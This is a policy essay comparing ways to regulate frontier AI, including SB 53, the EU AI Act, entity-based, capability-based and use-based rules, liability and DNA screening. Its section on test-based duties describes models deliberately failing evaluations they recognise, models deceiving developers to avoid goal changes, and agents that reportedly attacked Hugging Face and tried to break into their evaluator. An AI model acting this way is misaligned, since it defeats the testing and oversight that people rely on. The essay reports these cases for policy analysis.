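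The attorney general could have acted sooner, but perhaps not much sooner. Ordinary rulemaking in California includes at least 45 days for public comment and a legal review of up to 30 working days, so a simple change might take about six months. The state's privacy agency took more than 13 months to make its rules on automated decisions, from the start of the formal process in November 2024 until the rules took effect in January 2026.

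The amendment kept the decision with the legislature, which debates and votes in public, rather than with the attorney general, who is also elected. It also stopped one office from both deciding which companies the law covers and prosecuting them.

Legislators left some of the law flexible. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule in place of parts of SB 53 if the rule is at least as strict. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, review them every year, and must publish the new version with reasons within 30 days of a material change. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these updates, along with the regular reports to the state, as a continuous feedback loop. A company can therefore change its safety practices within weeks, but the state needs a new statute to change which companies must have them.

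### Delegated acts and codes of practice in the EU

Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, as methods and hardware improve. The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, a regulation that fills in or updates details of a law. It first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

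This is quicker than amending the Act, but the threshold appears to have stayed at 10^25 since 2024. Officials may hesitate to use their power to update it because any new number will bring some companies under the law or release others from it.

The Commission can also classify a single model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Commission may consider the model's size, cost, test results and number of users, including whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use it. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. This deals with small but dangerous models better than California's law does, but it lets officials make a decision about one named company.

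A code of practice is a way to update the details of the duties rather than the list of models. Independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose models after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The experts can revise a testing method in the code without a vote in Parliament. But companies don't have to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Other companies could leave if a revision made the code much stricter, so the drafters have some reason to keep it acceptable to companies.

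### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again, because the law ends unless they renew it. The discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan set a three-year expiry date. Such a date gives officials no new power, and anyone who wants to keep the law will lose it if legislators do not act.

A useful law with an expiry date may lapse for unrelated reasons. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, expired at the end of September 2025 when Congress failed to agree on a budget, although nobody had decided that the protections were out of date. Congress revived it about six weeks later in the bill that ended the government shutdown. An AI safety law could lapse in the same way, and companies opposed to it would only have to delay a vote on renewing it.

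### Standards applied by private verifiers

California has also chosen a more flexible method. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, creates a commission to write safety standards that private auditors apply. A California State Assembly analysis describes the July version of the bill, before the final amendments. In that version, the commission's seven members, including people from AI companies, universities and civil society, would review the standards at least once a year. The standards would be voluntary, and a company would not become liable just for failing to meet one.

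The advocacy group Encode asked for the legislature to appoint a meaningful share of the commission's members, and the bill's author agreed to give each house one appointment. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also objected that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's rulemaking procedure, which includes public comment and court review.

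The Chamber is right about the expertise, but the slow consensus process it prefers resembles the one that delayed the EU's high-risk duties. Its point about procedure matters more now that California may make standards compulsory. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn those standards into test procedures, according to UA.News.

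A verifier could replace a saturated test within weeks, without waiting for officials. But two verifiers might choose tests of different difficulty, and a company would prefer the verifier with the easier test unless the state assigned verifiers to companies. Putting the commission's standards through ordinary rulemaking, as the Assembly committee suggested, would give the public more control but make updates slower. If a new danger appeared just after a yearly review, it could be a year before the next one. If rulemaking then took 6 to 13 months, the revised standard could arrive 18 to 25 months after the danger appeared.

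### Acting early or waiting

The argument over when to regulate is a version of the Collingridge dilemma. Early rules may lock in mistakes, while late ones may come after a serious accident or once AI companies are too rich and politically powerful to regulate. According to Mondaq, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* used the history of the internet, consumer products and energy to argue for early intervention.

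A November 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment calls this an evidence dilemma and accepts that both dangers are real. It presents SB 53 as a partial way out, since a law that makes companies disclose risks can produce the evidence for better laws later. It also says that California's first choices in applying the law, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages risk for years. In saying so, it concedes that even a light law can entrench mistakes. The study's lead writer, Scott Singer, and one of its contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had worked on the 2025 report that proposed the approach, so the study is not an outsider's assessment. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

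So far, California's experience suggests that its early law was too weak. In September 2025 legislators removed a future audit requirement from SB 53, dropped contractors from its whistleblower protections, and limited some reportable incidents to those that caused harm. Fourteen months later, the state recommended restoring contractor protection, requiring independent verification, and making companies report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The recommendations come from an administration that wants stronger rules, so they aren't neutral evidence. They also don't show that a heavier law in 2024 would have been better, since it might have entrenched other mistakes.

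Anthropic's change of mind gives some support to waiting. In March 2024 the company wrote that it was not obvious which testing standards would work, and that the way to find out was to try some. By June 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory tests and a power to block releases, as in aviation. Two years of experience had apparently made the company more confident about what to require. But the companies had meanwhile become much more powerful. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues.

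The companies' wealth has not yet put them beyond regulation. Newsom signed dozens of AI bills in September 2026, and the year's cyberattacks increased support for stronger ones. But the attacks are also evidence for the other fear, that rules come only after harm. Some people in AI safety have concluded that it is already too late for policy to prevent a disaster, a view Hashim and colleagues call premature and defeatist.

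Carnegie's answer also depends on timing. The legislature receives anonymised incident summaries only once a year, beginning in January 2027, and a law based on the first summaries would normally take effect in 2028. If dangers grow over five years, California can learn from several rounds of reports. If full recursive self-improvement becomes possible in the summer of 2027, as Wiblin thinks it could, the state will have received only one round by then.

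### Whether flexible law needs delegation

Critics who say that law can't keep up with AI often also distrust officials with wide powers. It is hard to satisfy both complaints, because the usual way to keep a law current is to let someone other than the legislature change it. The main alternatives differ in what happens if legislators do nothing.

| Way of updating | Who decides | If legislators do nothing |
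|---|---|---|
| New statute, including SB 53's yearly recommendations | Legislature | The old rule stays |
| Formula written into the statute | Legislature, in advance | The rule changes on schedule |
| Expiry date | Legislature | The rule ends |
| EU delegated act | European Commission | The Commission's change takes effect |
| Rulemaking by a state official | The official, subject to court review | The official's change takes effect |
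| Standards applied by private verifiers | A commission and the verifiers | Standards and tests can keep changing |

A formula is the best way to avoid delegation when the rule is a number. Suppose a statute halved its compute threshold every year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years the threshold would be about 3.4 times too high, compared with 27 times if it had stayed fixed, so the formula would help a lot even though legislators had misjudged the rate. But legislators can't use a formula to choose the successor to a broken test or to detect that written reasoning has become harder to monitor. Those decisions need people who follow the technology closely, and a legislature that wants them made within weeks has to delegate them.

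Letting an agency revise a threshold gives it much less power than officials used in the Fable shutdown, when they acted against one company by private letter with hardly any court review. A revised threshold can apply to every developer, take effect after a notice period, and come with published reasons. The statute can also limit the agency's discretion, for example by letting it set the threshold between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP but not add new duties. Someone who objects to the Fable order could accept this arrangement without contradiction.

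Some risk of abuse would remain, because there are so few frontier developers. If only one company had a model between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, an agency could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 and burden that company alone with a rule that looked general. Courts could ask for technical reasons, but they would probably defer to the agency on much of the science.

Congress would also find it harder than the European Parliament to take back a mistaken delegation. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote alone. Congress must pass a law, which the president can veto, and the president's officials may have written the rule in question. An expiry date on the delegated power would help, because officials would lose it unless Congress renewed it, while the duties in the statute would stay in force.

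## Narrower instruments aimed at companies, capabilities, uses and supplies

Legislators could tie legal duties to something other than training compute, such as a company's size, a proven dangerous ability, a particular use or harm, or the supplies an attacker needs. Such rules can work without requiring the state's permission to train a model, so they avoid some side effects of heavy regulation. But they also miss some dangers that heavy regulation is meant to prevent.

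### Rules for the largest companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the developer as a whole instead of its models one by one. Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could count only spending on computing power.

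They object to model-based rules partly because of the familiar weakness of compute thresholds. Their newer point is that some dangers do not come from the properties of any model. A company might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a company has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous unpublished biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Separate tests of the two could look reassuring even if the agent could query the weaker model.

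Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company, because it keeps changing its products and may use a faulty model to build or guard the next one. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve drugs one at a time. But a failure elsewhere in a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so many financial rules apply to the bank as a whole.

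An entity-based rule determines which companies have duties, but those duties can be light or heavy. A light version would require companies to disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter one might require a company to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to bring in outside auditors before especially risky decisions. A heavy version would impose site licences and constant inspection, as at nuclear power plants. Entity-based licensing would therefore still be heavy regulation, but of fewer companies.

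Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models they are training, storing or using. Between reports, a company would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. Nobody would have to decide, as SB 53 requires, whether an update had produced a "substantially modified" model. The duties also wouldn't depend on release, so a company couldn't postpone them by keeping a model in-house.

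A company could try to divide its research among several smaller firms, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few developers are at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious. This works well against subsidiaries, but a large company that pays an independent start-up to train a model, and then licenses the model, would be a harder case. An entity rule also would not by itself stop a company from moving abroad.

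### Anthropic's test and the small dangerous firm

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines a compute threshold with two financial ones. A developer must meet both of these conditions before the framework's duties apply:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

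The "or" in the second condition closes the gap in SB 53 that exempts a heavily funded start-up with little revenue from the duties of large developers. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because a company must have revenue above $5 billion and also meet the $10 billion spending test, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Only companies in that tier would have to hire licensed verifiers to judge whether their safety plans were adequate. A start-up that spent $12 billion over three years but had less than $5 billion in revenue would be exempt.

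Some investors want revenue to be the main test. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues that limits based on compute or training cost can't separate small companies from large ones, since both are trying to build successful models. Revenue is a fair measure of which companies can afford lawyers, but it doesn't determine how dangerous a model is.

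These tests would all miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Suppose a company with 40 employees spends $60 million a year, earns $10 million, and trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that is unusually good at designing viruses. This company would fall below Anthropic's compute threshold and both financial ones. Such firms become more likely as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $11 million after three years, even if chips became no cheaper.

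Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer to this. If only a few firms behind the frontier had such models, a second entity-based rule could cover them. If many did, governments might consider strict controls on who could use or possess a powerful model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Anthropic also concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train. It would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

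A financial threshold should still need fewer revisions than a technical one, because the leading companies change less often than their models. It will also become outdated eventually. Anthropic would adjust its proposed revenue threshold for inflation, but if research spending keeps growing, a $1 billion research budget could become ordinary. The law would then cover more companies than intended, though all of them could afford to comply.

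### Duties that begin with a test result

Legislators could cover the small virus-design firm by basing duties on what a model can do. Evaluators might test whether a model gives someone without specialist training serious help in making a biological weapon. If it did, the developer would have to protect the weights against theft, restrict who could use the model, and tell the government. The developer of a large but harmless model would have none of these duties.

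Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Congress should have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition of frontier AI based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. The EU AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. A relative definition keeps up with the frontier, but a model that can help make a weapon could fall outside the definition once better models appeared, while remaining just as dangerous.

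The main practical difficulty with a capability trigger is timing, because developers can't test the finished model until training ends. By then the company has paid for the model and its staff can use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training. Developers can test saved copies along the way, but a half-trained model may fail a task that the finished one can do. A capability trigger is therefore better suited to duties about security and release than to deciding whether to train the model.

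It can also discourage testing, because a company has a reason not to look for an alarming result if finding one brings expensive duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on the companies for most of what it knows about these risks. A law could require testing and use company size or training compute as a first filter for who must do it, as the Institute for Law & AI suggests for compute. The small virus-design firm would still be exempt unless legislators set the threshold very low.

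Even tests run in good faith can miss a dangerous ability. If a model completes a harmful task in 1 percent of attempts, evaluators who try 100 times have about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of never seeing it succeed. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer and tries 1,000 times will almost certainly get one. Evaluators will also underestimate a model if they give it fewer tools, or less computing power per answer, than an attacker would.

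More attempts won't help if the model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. A model might succeed in 30 percent of real attempts but deliberately fail whenever it recognises a test, say four times out of five. Evaluators would then measure a success rate of 6 percent. If duties began at 20 percent, they wouldn't apply to this model, and repeating the test would only measure the 6 percent more precisely.

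In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan described preliminary experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, and noted that researchers disagreed about what the results implied for real use. According to Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents have since tried to break into the system evaluating them. This gives evaluators a reason to consider that a model may interfere with a test, though breaking in is different from deliberately failing. Evaluators can check the model's behaviour in ordinary use, and can train a copy to do well on the dangerous task, which makes an ability harder to hide.

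Anthropic's framework uses test results for a more modest purpose. A developer would have to publish a new report when it made a model generally available that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research, or when it released a model of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards. A mistaken test would then leave the public with a missing or misleading report, whereas the same mistake could be disastrous if permission to release a model that could help make weapons depended on the test alone.

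### Rules for particular uses

Use-based rules apply when someone uses AI for a regulated activity. Maldonado's examples include Colorado and California laws on automated decisions and changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act, which address problems such as discrimination and misuse of data. State rules on companion chatbots are also use-based. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the freeze on state laws in the federal discussion draft of June 2026 would not have blocked them.

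These rules give developers little reason to move. A bank that refuses loans unfairly breaks the law whether its model was built in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and whether its weights are open or closed. Sector regulators also know their industries, so a health agency can judge an AI system that reads scans by how many tumours it misses, without estimating its training compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the common assumption that use-based rules are lighter. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and larger business users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems involved in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or insurance. At least a dozen states had proposed the same basic framework.

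The Texas bill defined "decision" so broadly that the term could include minor steps leading up to one. An employer might need an assessment if it advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement, or if it used a chatbot to help write the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a court might reject such readings as absurd, but a business would have to decide whether to comply before any court had ruled.

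*Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a related point by contrasting a bank with a small dental practice. Installing a lending system is already a large project for a bank, so some extra paperwork makes little difference. Suppose an assessment costs $2,000. That is 0.02 percent of the price of a $10 million lending system, but more than eight times the price of a dentist's $240-a-year chatbot subscription, so the dentist may decide not to use AI at all.

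Use-based rules are least helpful against the dangers that led governments to consider regulating frontier AI. A user usually can't detect a fault that arose in training, and may be the person the model deceives. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers yet. Criminals won't comply with a requirement to assess impacts, and many of their uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. Sector rules are useful against unfair lending and bad medical advice, but they can't replace rules for developers.

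### Liability when the losses are too large

Liability applies after harm occurs. If a court finds that a developer caused an injury by failing to take reasonable care, the developer pays the victim. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it can choose the cheapest method. The standard of care can also change as technology does, because the court can ask what a careful company would have done at the time. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a duty to take reasonable care to prevent severe harms, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that tort law already imposed such a duty.

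Liability deters poorly when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a precaution reduces the yearly probability of a disaster by Δ*p*. If the disaster would cause harm *H*, the precaution saves society Δ*p* × *H* a year on average. A company with assets *A* can't pay more than it has, and victims may be able to prove their case only with probability *q*. The company's own expected saving is therefore:

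Δ*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

A precaution that cuts the yearly risk of a $100 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent is worth $500 million a year to society. A company with $2 billion in assets would save only $10 million a year by taking it, even if victims could always prove their case. If they could prove it one time in four, the saving would fall to $2.5 million, and the company would have no financial reason to spend $3 million on the precaution.

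Economists call this limit on what a defendant can pay the judgment-proof problem. It is less serious for the largest developers. Anthropic's stock market valuation of $1.3 trillion is far above $100 billion, though a disaster could destroy much of that value before victims collected anything, and a severe pandemic could still cost several trillion dollars. The damage from almost any catastrophe would exceed the small virus-design company's assets.

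Proving causation is hard even against a rich company. In an ordinary American civil case, the victim must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a model raises a terrorist's chance of success from 10 percent to 15 percent, and the attack succeeds. The model accounts for 5 of those 15 percentage points, so the probability that it caused the success is one third. The developer might owe nothing, although its model raised the chance of a successful attack by half. The victims would also need to know that the terrorist had used the model, and a publisher of open weights may have no record of that use.

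A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, which would increase the money available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect the companies. But insurers cap their cover and would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. Fines for careless conduct don't require proof that the conduct caused an injury, but someone has to discover the carelessness. Liability therefore works best alongside rules that require developers to keep records and report incidents. Anthropic's framework would keep both, since complying with a federal safety law would not make a developer immune from claims under state law.

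### Screening DNA orders and repairing software

A terrorist with advice from a model still needs biological material. Companies that sell synthetic DNA make it to order from genetic sequences that customers send them. They can screen orders by using software to compare each one with sequences from dangerous organisms, and by checking the identity of customers who want sequences of concern. Anthropic wants governments to require this screening of DNA suppliers and of companies that make benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories print DNA themselves. The screening would cover predicted hazards as well as known ones, because AI design tools could produce a harmful sequence that does not closely resemble any known hazard.

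Screening works equally well whether the terrorist used an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook, so it gives AI developers no reason to hide their work or move. But the DNA trade has its own leakage problem, because if 95 percent of suppliers screen their orders, a determined terrorist will look for the other 5 percent. He might also divide a sequence into short pieces and order them from several companies, none of which would see anything suspicious. Suppliers would need to share information, and countries would need compatible rules. Even perfect screening would not stop someone from taking a pathogen from nature or a laboratory, so Anthropic also proposes vetting people with access to the most dangerous pathogens.

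Repairing software would similarly make cyberattacks harder. The federal discussion draft would have authorised grants to people who maintain critical open-source software, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have required frontier developers to give these maintainers controlled access to their models, so that they could look for flaws before attackers did. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the draft's sponsors later divided most of it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September.

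Finding more flaws isn't enough, because a published fix shows attackers what was wrong, and open models can already turn such fixes into working attacks. If an attack takes one day to build, a hospital that takes 30 days to install the fix is exposed for 29 days, and one that takes five days is exposed for four. Anthropic therefore wants binding schedules for installing fixes in critical infrastructure, and enough money for the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws, each in under seven days. The framework would also fund the replacement of old equipment that can't be updated.

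### The argument for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who opposed licensing in 2023, make a broader case for such defences in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They define resilience as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does.

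The essay argues that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A persuasive email, for example, might be advertising or an attempt to steal a password. An email provider can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links lead, so it is better placed to block the fraud. The essay therefore puts the main defences against misuse downstream of the model.

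Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting access to powerful models makes society more fragile. Falling costs will eventually make the restrictions ineffective, leaving people who relied on them with weak defences. Until then, a few companies will supply everyone, so a fault in one model could affect a large part of the economy. Wide access would let more defenders find and repair weaknesses.

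Their argument depends heavily on the time available. The essay distinguishes progress in the laboratory from adoption by society, so METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled does not refute it. But slow adoption protects workers and institutions from sudden change better than it protects computer systems from attack, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI.

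Biology is a harder case than computing because human bodies can't be patched like software, and a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Anthropic's framework proposes measures that would help sooner, including stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, cleaner indoor air, and monitoring that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen. All of these would also help in a natural pandemic. Anthropic acknowledges that resilience against AI systems that escape human control is much less developed.

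Anthropic expects much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, yet it recommends many of the same defences. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law also includes a strategy for biological defence and cybersecurity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Such wide agreement is a good reason to start work on these defences, especially since stockpiles and monitoring systems take years to build. The agreement is also convenient for the AI companies, because taxpayers, hospitals and utilities would pay for most of the work. If dangerous models arrive within a year or two, many of the defences won't be ready, and duties on developers would have to provide the missing protection.

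### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Defences downstream of the model can also affect how careful developers are. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak safety rule for the companies that adapt AI models can leave the final product less safe than no rule would.

Their model has two players, a generalist that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The generalist then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist sees the result, adds its own investment and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. If either refuses to take part, both get nothing.

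In the paper's basic example, the players split the revenue equally. Let *α*₀ and *β*₀ be the performance and safety that the generalist provides, and *α*₁ and *β*₁ the levels in the final product. The payoffs are:

Generalist: ½(*α*₁ + *β*₁) − *α*₀² − *β*₀²

Specialist: ½(*α*₁ + *β*₁) − (*α*₁ − *α*₀)² − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

With no rule, each player adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.4, the product's safety falls to 0.4, even though it already exceeded that minimum. The generalist can stop investing in safety, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.4 alone. The generalist's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves the 0.0625 it was spending, so it is better off.

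In this example, the rule backfires at levels between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the generalist loses too much revenue by cutting back. At 0.5 or above, the specialist must deliver at least as much safety as the market would have provided without the rule. The same equations give the payoffs for four versions of the rule.

| Rule | Safety from generalist | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
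|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the generalist | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.3525 | 0.45 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

The last rule doubles the product's safety and raises both payoffs by about 17 percent. Without it, each player pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the generalist had invested. A rule that binds both prevents this. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device that companies might be willing to pay for.

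The authors prove that if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both players would invest in safety and performance without regulation, some weak rule for the specialist will backfire. Renegotiating the revenue split doesn't reliably prevent this, since backfiring also occurred in their simulations of three different ways to bargain. The proof that stronger rules can benefit both players also assumes that investing in safety doesn't change the cost of performance too much. In the model, a rule for the generalist alone never backfires.

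These results depend on strong assumptions. The proofs cover one generalist and one specialist, with no competitors. Safety is a single number that everyone can measure, both players know each other's costs, and nobody evades the rule. The specialist can add safety but can't reduce it, although the authors note that adapting a real model can weaken its safeguards. Revenue also rises with safety, as if customers would pay for every improvement. That may be true of a medical assistant that makes fewer mistakes. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that would mostly harm other people, and if the market provided no safety without a rule, the rule could not reduce it.

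The theory therefore counts most against weak use-based rules for ordinary products. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the think tank CSIS. That makes them closer to the rule for the generalist. One state's regulation of hiring software would also be unlikely to make a large developer neglect safety, since most of its customers would be elsewhere or in other businesses. The risk would be greater if Congress regulated only the companies that use AI, because a developer could then expect nearly all its American customers to make up for the safety work it stopped doing.

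Legislators can reduce these weaknesses by combining the instruments. They could use company size to decide who must test models, and test results to decide which models need stronger protection. Sector law and liability would cover the more ordinary harms. Of the four families, only supply controls and public defences would still offer much protection against a dangerous, untested model from a small firm.

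| Family | Displacement | Democratic oversight | Rule obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Spares small firms and covers internal use; large firms may still move abroad or work through partners | Officials can follow everything a company does; the public learns only what the law makes public | Slow, but a fixed sum of money loses its meaning and small firms may become dangerous |
| Capabilities | Leaves harmless models alone; developers may avoid testing or keep a dangerous model inside | Depends on experts, and some tests must stay secret | Tests wear out, and models may learn to recognise them |
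| Uses and harms | Little reason to move development; some businesses may give up using AI | Sector agencies and courts can act openly, but often only after harm | Broad standards last well; lists of regulated uses miss new ones |
| Supplies and defences | Little effect on AI developers; attackers look for suppliers that do not screen | Legislatures control the budgets, but the public gains no power over AI companies | Works whichever model an attacker uses; hazard lists and software need constant updating |

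## What the first transparency laws caught and missed

California's SB 53, the first American frontier AI law to take effect, is light and narrow. It covers developers based on their training compute and revenue, requires them to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, and otherwise does not restrict what they build. It had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the law faced an unexpectedly hard test in its first year.

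### How SB 53 works

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it judges risks, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses national and international standards. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the framework. But the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to write a vague one.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cyber risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI, interpreting a rule it had written itself, replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work on their own for long periods.

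Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law does not define "discover". A company with poor monitoring may discover an incident late and still report it on time.

Every three months, large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, according to the statutory text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The law also exempts the summaries and incident reports from public-records requests. This secrecy protects security details but prevents outsiders from checking whether a company sent anything useful.

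Employees can help fill that gap. A developer can't punish a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger, and a large developer must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. If an employee sues and shows that the company retaliated, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer with other duties who discovers a problem may not qualify, and a contractor does not.

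SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million floor. The penalty applies only to large developers, according to the National Law Review summary. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no civil penalty under the law for failing to do so. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, although employees can bring their own retaliation cases.

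### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million. These duties begin in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of their effects.

Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year from January 2028. California's legislators considered yearly audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but dropped the idea.

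An audit's findings depend on the question the auditor has to answer. Suppose a company's framework promises to test each model for ten hours before release. An auditor who checks only whether the company kept its promise would pass it after ten hours of testing, even if a serious test needed a thousand. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for an independent "crash test" of the model itself. Under its proposal, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide how much risk was acceptable, in consultation with other agencies and outside experts.

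### The first year's record

The clearest output of SB 53 is the frameworks, but the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail, however. SB 53 made the practice compulsory and introduced a penalty for false statements and broken commitments.

The confidential parts are much harder to judge. In early 2026, Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system, so developers had to use contact details on its website. It has since opened a portal where companies and members of the public can report incidents. There appears to be no public count of the incident reports or internal-risk summaries it has received. Yearly summaries starting in 2027 will combine and anonymise the reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency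 bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether ten incidents happened at one company or at five.

No enforcement action under SB 53 has come to light. Companies may have complied, no incident may have met the definition, or officials may have missed violations. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right until Cal OES publishes something.

The Carnegie Endowment study of November 2026 is mostly a guide to putting the law into practice, but it also concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. Besides Cuéllar's move to Anthropic, one of its writers now works at Cal OES and one of its advisers at OpenAI.

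Nobody seems to have measured whether SB 53 moved any work out of California or delayed any release. Developers kept releasing frontier models throughout the year, and the best-documented interruptions, at Anthropic and OpenAI, had other causes. A company can usually prepare the required report while it finishes the model, so a long delay would be surprising.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill, also objected in 2025 that developers would have to spend significant time and resources on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". There is no estimate of how much effort this has taken. The objection is now weaker for cyberattacks, since models have broken into outside systems, but nothing in 2026 reached the scale of catastrophe that SB 53 describes.

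### Why the Hugging Face attack could fall outside the law

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and it is uncertain whether the Hugging Face attack matches any of them.

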